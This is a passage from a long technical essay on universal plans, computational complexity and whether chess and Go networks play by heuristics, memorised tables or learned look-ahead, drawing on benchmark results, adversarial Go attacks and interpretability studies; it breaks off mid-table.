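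Blockhead never represents a future arrangement of blocks, so it is a general procedure without look-ahead, although it takes many small steps between moves and uses the markers to track its progress. Ginsberg asked only for "some amount of inference at run time", and moving markers might qualify. Even so, the example shows that an agent can handle a vast number of situations with a small circuit and no planning.

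### Plans as stored results

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) takes a middle position between an agent that works out everything on the spot and one that stores everything. Schoppers thought that Ginsberg was defending the first extreme against the second. He found both undesirable, but he defended using more storage. Universal plans cache reactions to whole classes of situations, which means they store the reactions so that the agent doesn't have to work them out again. This shortens the average response time but takes up storage.

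*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) begins by distinguishing plans that specify an action for every situation from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought all three of them agreed on this distinction. His count is a problem only for the first kind of plan. He had already written that he would not dispute that an agent could prepare for every fairly likely situation, and perhaps for "the vaguely likely ones" too. He objected that caches don't address the main difficulty, which is deciding what to do when no stored plan applies.

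That concession is a large one for chess networks. Games between competent players reach only a tiny and fairly uniform part of the 4.8×10^44 legal positions, so a network could play well in nearly every real game by using stored rules that fail on most legal positions. Ginsberg still worried that an agent with a fixed approximate plan cannot improve its answer by thinking for longer. A network that does the same amount of arithmetic for every move also has this limitation, however it chooses its moves.

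Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, rejected Ginsberg's assumption that the sensors are independent and estimated plan size from the number of states that can actually occur. For w states, an average plan should grow as w/log w, which is still enormous. By his estimate, a world of N blocks has about N^N states, but his universal plans for it grew only as N^3. For 45 blocks, that means about 10^74 states but a plan size of about 90,000, ignoring constant factors.

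He traced this saving to variables. A rule like "if any block x is on top of the block you need, put x on the table" covers every block that x could stand for. Blockhead's markers do the same job, since a marker stands for whatever block it happens to be on. Schoppers also derived a general estimate, in which variables raise w/log w to the power

log p / log(p + (b − 1)v),

where p is the number of conditions for each action, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of things a variable can stand for. With four conditions, two new variables and seven possible values, the power is 1/2. A plan for 10^40 states then shrinks from about 10^38 to about 10^19. That is still too big for a network with a trillion parameters, so variables alone don't always make a plan small enough. The blocks world does much better than that because its structure is so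 simple.

### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000), thought neither side had settled the question rigorously. Extending a result from *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996), they asked whether every planning problem of a standard kind has a universal plan that is both small and fast. In these problems, a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action requires some facts to hold and changes others.

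"Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and the time needed to choose one action grow polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, eventually overtakes every fixed power.

A plan also has to work, and the weakest condition Jonsson and colleagues consider useful is *acceptance-completeness*. If the goal is reachable from a state, an agent that starts there and follows the plan must reach the goal in finitely many steps. The agent may take detours, and the plan need not recognize states from which the goal is unreachable.

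A decision tree can easily meet this condition by testing every fact once and storing the first action of a shortest solution for each state, which makes it fast but huge. A planning program that works out a shortest solution from scratch before every action and returns only the first step meets it just as easily, and is small but slow. In chess, these correspond to the complete table of best moves and the short program that tries every continuation.

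Each solution has to be as short as possible, because otherwise the agent might never finish. Suppose the goal is to open a door in a room that also has a lamp. A planner that always proposes "flip the lamp switch, then open the door" gives a correct solution every time. But if the agent carries out only the first action and then asks again, it will flip the switch forever.

Jonsson and colleagues proved that no method can provide plans that are small, fast and acceptance-complete for all these problems, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2^n possible assignments.

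The proof turns all puzzles with n variables into one planning problem with different starting states:

1. The facts record which variables the agent has set to true or false, and which clauses it has ticked off. At most 8n^3 clauses are possible.
2. The agent can set a variable that it has not set yet, or tick off a clause that its settings make true. Its goal is to have every possible clause ticked.
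3. For a particular puzzle, the starting state has ticks beside all the clauses that the puzzle does not contain. The agent can therefore reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
4. No action undoes an earlier one, so every solution takes at most 8n^3 + 2n steps. Anyone with a small, fast and complete universal plan could follow it for that many steps and find out whether the puzzle has a solution.

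This would make every 3-SAT puzzle easy for anyone who had the right plan for its size. Each size would need its own plan, and there might be no practical way to find it, so this would not quite be a general method for solving 3-SAT. Even so, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that having one small aid for each puzzle size would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

The hierarchy sorts questions into levels of increasing complexity. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding out whether there is an assignment that works. At the next level, the question can be whether there is an x such that a condition holds for *every* y, as when a chess player looks for a move that works against every reply. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". If the hierarchy collapsed as the theorem describes, two levels would be enough to express every question in it. That would be roughly like being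 able to restate any mate-in-five problem, on boards of any size, as a question about one move and one reply on a board not much bigger. Most theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

The theorem holds even when each action requires at most two facts and never makes a fact false. It also applies to any mechanism, including variables, clever encodings and neural networks. Bart Selman had earlier proved a similar result for plans that always give the shortest solution, whereas this theorem covers plans that give any solution.

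But the theorem covers every mechanism, so it can't be used to distinguish a table from a program that thinks. It rules out small planning programs that finish thinking in polynomial time as well as small tables. Ginsberg was right that an agent can't always rely on a small table without thinking, but under the theorem, thinking can overcome that limit only if it can take more than polynomial time. A chess network is small and fast whether it uses heuristics or searches internally, so a theorem of this sort could at most show that the network fails on some positions, whichever method it uses.

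### A board with 64 squares

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* sums up the theorem by saying that reactive plans cannot be compact, efficient and correct all at once in the general case. The theorem doesn't apply to chess alone, because polynomial growth is a property of a series of ever larger problems, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. Jonsson and colleagues likewise note that any single universal plan is trivially polynomial because its input has a fixed size.

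We may learn very little about a quantity's value at n = 64 from knowing how it grows with n. The polynomial n^100 is about 10^180 when n = 64, while the exponential 2^(n/100) is only about 1.6. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play on an n×n chessboard grows exponentially with n. Their theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns programs that can play on every board size and gives no useful figure for the ordinary board.

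An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than exhaustive search without making it any faster in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle has to be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than exhaustive search. For the version with the best bound, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer.

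The theorem on universal plans is also about worst cases. A plan is incomplete if it fails from even one solvable starting state. Yet programs routinely solve large SAT puzzles that arise in practice. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that still need a method that is fast in every case. Positions from chess games could similarly be much easier than the hardest legal positions. Nobody has shown that they are, but the theorem gives no reason to doubt it.

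Chess networks also don't have to be perfect, and in the blocks world a lower standard makes the problem much easier. Finding the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks is at least as hard as 3-SAT, while finding some way is easy. Blockhead doesn't look for the shortest. Allowing a few mistakes hardly reduces the storage needed for arbitrary functions, but for a structured task it can make an infeasible problem easy.

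Jonsson and colleagues found another way around their theorem by allowing randomness and a small risk of error. If every action can be undone, the agent can choose its actions at random. This plan takes almost no storage and chooses each action quickly. The agent will probably reach the goal eventually if it is reachable, but this can take a very long time. With only 20 yes-or-no facts, their general bound allows about 6×10^18 steps before the agent can report with 90% confidence that the goal is out of reach. The plan still counts as fast because the definition limits only the time for each step. A plan can therefore meet this kind of formal condition and still perform very badly.

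### Which assumptions have failed?

The theorem on universal plans assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT, because the whole hierarchy would collapse to its lowest level if P equalled NP. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

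Another popular assumption has already failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. Many results in computer science showed that a problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, the refutation removes a reason for thinking those problems are hard but doesn't make them easy.

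The refutation doesn't affect the theorem on universal plans, which doesn't rely on that hypothesis. The new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so it doesn't provide the small, fast aids that would collapse the hierarchy. But the refutation shows the risk of treating widely used hardness assumptions as facts. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. It rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

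That proof gives a size bound for a particular function, which is what an argument against compressed tables would need. The function is the permanent of an n×n grid of numbers. To calculate it directly, we choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all n! choices. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign. Both sums have n! products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes about n^3 steps. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent has no polynomial-size shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

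The proved minimum for the permanent grows as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the minimum for a 64×64 grid would be about 1,900 operations, which is fewer than the 4,096 steps needed just to read every number in the grid.

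## Do chess and Go networks play well where they have nothing stored?

A network trained on 530 million chess positions has been trained on about one in 10^36 of the legal ones. No theorem shows how well it can play the rest, so researchers have to test it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test and introduced the Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters.

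### Grandmaster ratings without a search program

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which they rounded to 128 levels. They then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the label from the position and the move. To play a game, a short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

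The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. (A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%.) It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

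The network also had help from Stockfish, a search program, in finishing some won games. Its labels value every forced mate at 100%, so its scores don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes plays aimless moves in won positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

About 14.7% of the positions in a separate set of test games also occur in the training data, mostly positions from early in the game. For the puzzles, the overlap is 1.33%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the novelty of the positions "rules out memorization". They are right about verbatim tables, because even if the network solved every repeated puzzle from memory, it must have solved at least 95.3% of the new ones. But a puzzle counts as new even if it differs from a training position only in where one irrelevant pawn stands, and a rule that ignores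 that pawn could still solve it. The result is therefore no evidence against a compressed table.

### Could the network have stored its training labels?

A network too small to store the value of every chess position might still store the values it saw in training. With 128 levels, each value takes up to 7 bits, so the values of 530 million positions take up to 3.7×10^9 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest network can hold about 10^9 bits, roughly a quarter of that. The values can be compressed below 7 bits each because they are correlated. Consecutive positions in a game usually have similar values, and a player who is a queen ahead is nearly always winning. The largest network could hold all 530 million values if they compressed to about 1.8 bits each.

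The main networks learned the values of moves, though, and storing 15.3 billion of those values takes at most 1.1×10^11 bits, or about 110 times the largest network's capacity. These labels are correlated too, since many of the moves in a position lead to similar results. Nobody seems to have measured how far they can be compressed, so we can't tell from this arithmetic alone how much of the training data the network retains.

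The training procedure makes large-scale storage unlikely. Each label came up fewer than three times during training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's language models stored one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. Chess networks can memorize labels if they see them often enough. In a smaller experiment with only 10,000 games, each label came up about 300 times, and networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training labels at the expense of accuracy on new positions. With 100,000 games, the overfitting disappeared.

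The smallest of the three main networks is better evidence than the largest. With 9 million parameters, it can hold about 3.2×10^7 bits, enough to store the best moves for about 1% of its training positions, yet it solved 88.9% of the puzzles. Most of its good moves must therefore come from something that applies to many positions.

### Was Stockfish's search distilled into the network?

Ruoss and colleagues also say their results suggest that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation into a transformer. The results support this claim if it means only that the network's outputs approximate Stockfish's. They don't show that the network compares possible continuations as Stockfish does. A piece-square table also approximates Stockfish's values without any search, though much less accurately.

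A 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0% of the puzzles when its training labels came from Stockfish spending 50 milliseconds on each move, and 83.3% when Stockfish spent 500 milliseconds. If the network had learned to search, we might expect labels based on longer searches to help it. The result is only weak evidence that it had not, since a network that small may be unable to use the extra accuracy.

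The number of layers mattered more. With the number of parameters held constant, a network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, one with 8 solved 79.5%, and one with 16 solved 81.3%, while 32 layers brought no further gain. The figures are noisy, since the network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2. Good play therefore seems to need several steps that depend on one another. These steps could be search, or they could be heuristics that build on other heuristics. One heuristic might detect that a knight is pinned, and another might use that result to identify a pawn the knight protects as free to take.

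Adding a search program can make a chess network much stronger. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, it scored 2418 when it chose the move with the best predicted value, and 2858 when it searched for 400 steps before each move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, gained 478 points in the same way. These networks cannot already have been doing the equivalent of that search internally, or adding it would have helped much less.

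The networks may still look ahead a little. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites evidence from inside Leela's networks of representations of future moves. Strong players who examined the Google DeepMind network's games traced most of its losses against programs to one tactical blunder per game, such as a capture that loses a piece to a pawn move. Heuristics typically fail this way, but a shallow or unreliable search would too.

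### What stronger networks get right and wrong

Searchless chess networks have improved since 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2466 for a 191-million-parameter network, compared with 2299 for the Google DeepMind network on the same scale. The newer network solved 97.2% of the puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the older one in the same test. The newer network is still rated 2374 when it runs only once per move instead of once for every legal move.

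All these ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the Google DeepMind networks against Stockfish at 2505 for the largest and 2584 for the mid-sized one, which reverses their order. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues, who work with the same network, think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games.

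Miłosz and colleagues also measured how often this network finds a forced mate, by the number of moves the mate takes.

| Length of the mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer mates require more correct moves, but this explains only part of the decline in the network's success rate. If the position after the first move is about as hard as an ordinary mate one move shorter, the network finds the first move 99% of the time in a mate in two and about 75% of the time in a mate in five. A verbatim table would fail more often on longer mates only if they were rarer in its data. Limited look-ahead would produce this decline, but so would heuristics, because the signs of a distant mate are less visible on the board.

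When the network failed a puzzle, it ranked the right move second 71% of the time. Its ranking therefore narrows the options enough that, in most of these cases, a search program would only have to compare two moves.

Solving puzzles is also a narrower skill than playing chess, so a high puzzle score is weaker evidence of overall chess skill than it seems. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game have no winning move to find, and the copy may have learned to look for brilliant moves where none exist.

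Networks sometimes judge a position better than a deep search does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the weaker side built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The network assigned 92.8% of its move probability to the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as clearly won for the stronger side, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. Recognizing a fortress takes a general idea about the position, because no program can search far enough to establish the draw. This example was hand-picked, but it shows that a good answer in a hard position doesn't have to come from search.

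### Boards unlike the training data

All these tests use positions that could occur in ordinary games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used stranger ones in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move on the same Lichess positions, after removing every board where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start (three white queens, for example) or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise only when pawns promote, and they made up less than 1% of the data.

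The network could output illegal moves. About 30 of the 1,968 possible move codes are legal in a typical position, so random guessing would produce a legal move about 1.5% of the time.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
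| Games with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

A verbatim table has no entries for a board with fifteen knights, and copying a move from the most similar stored board would often be illegal. The network must have learned something about how each piece moves that doesn't depend on the rest of the board. That takes only a few compact rules and hardly any look-ahead. The exception is a pinned piece, which may not move because doing so would expose its own king to capture. To recognize a pin, a player has to consider the board after the move or know the pattern. All four of the network's illegal moves in the unusual puzzles were attempts to move a pinned piece, although it handled 338 other positions with pins correctly.

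Move quality is harder to judge. The network agrees with Stockfish much less often outside the puzzles, but a puzzle usually has one good move, whereas many opening moves are about equally good. A player with fifteen knights may also have dozens of ways to win. The low figures in the last rows of the table therefore exaggerate how badly the network plays.

Complete games avoid this problem. Chess960 randomly shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorized openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. On Lichess, its ratings for the two games were nearly the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because human opponents also rely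 on familiar patterns and so lose about as much from the shuffle, while Stockfish searches as usual.

Ruoss and colleagues saw a larger drop with their 9-million-parameter network, from a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network also falls to near amateur level in Chess960. So part of these networks' strength comes from knowledge of ordinary setups, but a network that depended on stored exact positions would presumably have done much worse than 1539.

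In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network still made legal moves about 96% of the time. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, and finished last. A programmer can adapt a search program to Horde by changing its rules and goal. The network receives only the board, not the goal, so it still evaluates positions as if it were playing ordinary chess. Its occasional wins as Black make sense because capturing pieces is usually good in both games. Its losses don't rule out an internal search, because that search would also have used the goal of ordinary chess.

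### Language models on random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose language models 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players.
- Nearby positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in a database of such games.
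- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

GPT-5, set to reason very little before answering, gave legal moves in 97% of the familiar positions, 79% of the nearby ones and 35% of the random ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same decline, giving legal moves in 48.4% and 28.0% of the random positions. Claude's figure is low partly because 40% of its answers there hit a length limit. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are out of date.

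Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models generalize poorly, since the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. Most of the illegal moves occur in positions with a check. Excluding those positions makes the decline smaller but does not eliminate it. For the older GPT-4o, the share of illegal moves in positions without a check rose from 32.7% in the nearby group to 51.7% in the random one.

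The evidence on move quality is weaker still. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. For GPT-5 with little reasoning, this loss averaged about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones. But Leela's loss also varied by a factor of about 14 between the kinds of position, even with two seconds of search per move. Much of GPT-5's decline could therefore reflect harder positions, although random positions are also unfamiliar to Leela.

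GPT-5 played much better when it reasoned for longer. In the nearby positions it no longer made any illegal moves, and its average loss fell by 85%. In the random positions, the share of legal moves rose from 35% to 88%. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorized knowledge, because 1,000 tokens of it reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in random ones. That comparison is misleading because the model used five times as many tokens on the random positions, so the same total improvement as in the familiar ones would have come to only 4.6% per 1,000 tokens. A more natural reading is that working through a position step by step partly makes up for missing patterns.

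When they did little reasoning, these models played sensibly in familiar positions but often broke the rules in random ones. Mészáros and colleagues' much smaller network almost always followed the rules on strange boards. The two tests used different positions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two systems can both play competently in familiar positions even when one's knowledge extends much further than the other's.

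### Endings with known answers

For positions with few pieces, tablebases show exactly which moves are mistakes. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in which a wrong move could worsen the result. It compared the network's first choice with the move Leela chose after 400 steps of search.

| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
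|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
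| **Total** | **20,687,264** | **47,586** | **714** |

Without search, the network made a mistake in one position in 435, or about 0.23%. With search, it made one in about 29,000. A version from near the start of training was wrong in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it. So the fully trained network made fewer mistakes without search than the early version made with it. Training can evidently replace much of the search, at least in simple endings.

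The counting argument does not rule out a lookup table for these endings. A list of correct moves for all 20.7 million positions takes about 10^8 bits, which would fit into about 29 million parameters. Near-perfect play in these endings is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned general rules, even though it is the most exact measurement available.

Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by how many moves it takes to reach mate, and the network without search tended to make more mistakes in groups with fewer positions. In the ending of queen against rook, where draws are rare, it got about 2% of the drawn positions wrong, compared with 0.15% of the won ones. This pattern could come from rules that fit the common cases and fail on rare exceptions, or from a partial table with more gaps where training examples were scarce.

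The network without search also made mistakes where mate was only a few moves away, and 400 steps of search corrected all of them. A network that reliably carried out even a shallow search internally should have avoided these mistakes. But a little search can also make the choice worse, because a search that cannot reach the end of the game still depends on the network's evaluation of the positions where it stops. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move. After 1,600 steps, the search ranked a king move that only draws first, because the network's evaluation of the resulting position was too high. The search returned to the pawn move for good only after 2,700 steps.

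### Superhuman Go programs and the ring

Networks without search also play Go well. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of strong players. It predicted the right move in 55% of positions and beat GNU Go, a conventional program, in 97% of games. In 2017, DeepMind reported a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network without search, just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier. So a network without search can play at a professional level in a game with 10^170 positions. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

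Even the full programs have large gaps in what they can handle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent plays Go badly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The strategy also worked on other Go programs, and a strong amateur learned to win with it without a computer's help.

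Rings of stones hardly ever arise in normal Go games, so KataGo's training probably included few of them. Perhaps the network computes whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, which works for most shapes but counts the same empty points twice on a ring. Such a rule would be compact and right almost everywhere, but badly wrong on one unusual kind of input. An opponent trained to look for weaknesses found this failure, which a random sample of ordinary games would almost never expose.

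More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The attacker still won 72% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, so this kind of failure isn't evidence that a program doesn't search. KataGo's search relied on a network that evaluated the ring incorrectly, and looking further ahead didn't help until the search could reach the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo trained on hand-made ring positions, a program trained against a series of new attackers, and a program that used a transformer instead of the usual type of Go network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle their training examples without learning a rule that covers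 rings in general.

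## What is found inside the networks, heuristics or look-ahead?

We can't determine whether a chess network uses heuristics or look-ahead from its moves or from the number of possible positions. Researchers have therefore examined several networks' activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

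### Reading activations and replacing them

Probing tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as the move a player should make two turns from now. Researchers record the activations for thousands of inputs and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict that information from them. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in some form, but perhaps only because the input does. The position on the board determines the best move, so a probe as strong as Stockfish could compute that move from the activations of a network that has learned nothing about chess. Researchers therefore use very simple probes and repeat the test on an untrained network with random parameters. Even then, a good result doesn't show that the network uses the information.

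Patching tests whether the network uses the information held in one of its parts. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail and save the activations from the second run. They then rerun the first input, replacing one part's activations with the saved ones. If the output changes a lot, that part carried information about the detail and the rest of the network relied on it. Ablation is a cruder version that sets one part's activations to zero or to their average value. Both methods can miss a part that has a backup elsewhere in the network, because the output then hardly changes.

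### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to one of Leela's networks, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They ran the network once per position, without a search program. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final lists for the squares the piece moves from and to. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also keep information about future moves in the lists for the squares where those moves land.

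In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they patched one square at a time. The second input was the same position with a small change, such as a missing piece. They selected changes that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, because shallow heuristics should mostly ignore such changes. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first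 move's landing square, patching the most sensitive remaining square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

In later layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, so the information seems to travel there from the third move's square. Jenner and colleagues found one of the routes it takes. Information moves between squares through 360 attention heads, each of which has a weight for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's square was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must have other routes too.

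Some heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads and identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked the information leaving the third move's square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do from a square it has not reached yet.

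They also trained a simple probe to find the third move's landing square, given the first move's. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results come from positions that favour look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 (2.5%) that Leela's network solved and the weaker network did not. This is a sensible way to test whether look-ahead exists, but it can't show how often Leela's network uses it in ordinary games. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where it lands elsewhere.

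A sceptic could also say that the network has stored a tactical pattern: sacrifice on g6 if a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape. Such a rule would also need information from h4, so patching h4 would have a similar effect. The movement heads make a large store of separate patterns less likely, because the network uses the same heads wherever the piece lands. Still, it is hard to say how a rule that includes a future move and its result differs from a small amount of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues don't make the stronger claim that the network searches. They followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others.

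### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. Probes for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, did poorly but still better than on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

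The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head mattered much, and researchers understand less well what the network does in those positions.

Probing alone does not show that a network uses the information it holds. Cruz's probes found information about the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves), but patching the squares where those replies landed had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. The network may not use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching one square at a time does not detect.

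Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares that matter for one line, the network often chose the other. A small internal search would behave this way, but so would a set of heuristics that scores each first move separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that in a newer Leela network, the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. If that counts as search, it is a small one that scores a few lines.

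The same paper breaks the newer network's activations down into features, each of which is active on particular squares in particular situations. For some features, the researchers wrote a rule for when the feature should be active, then measured the rule's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

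| The feature is active on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
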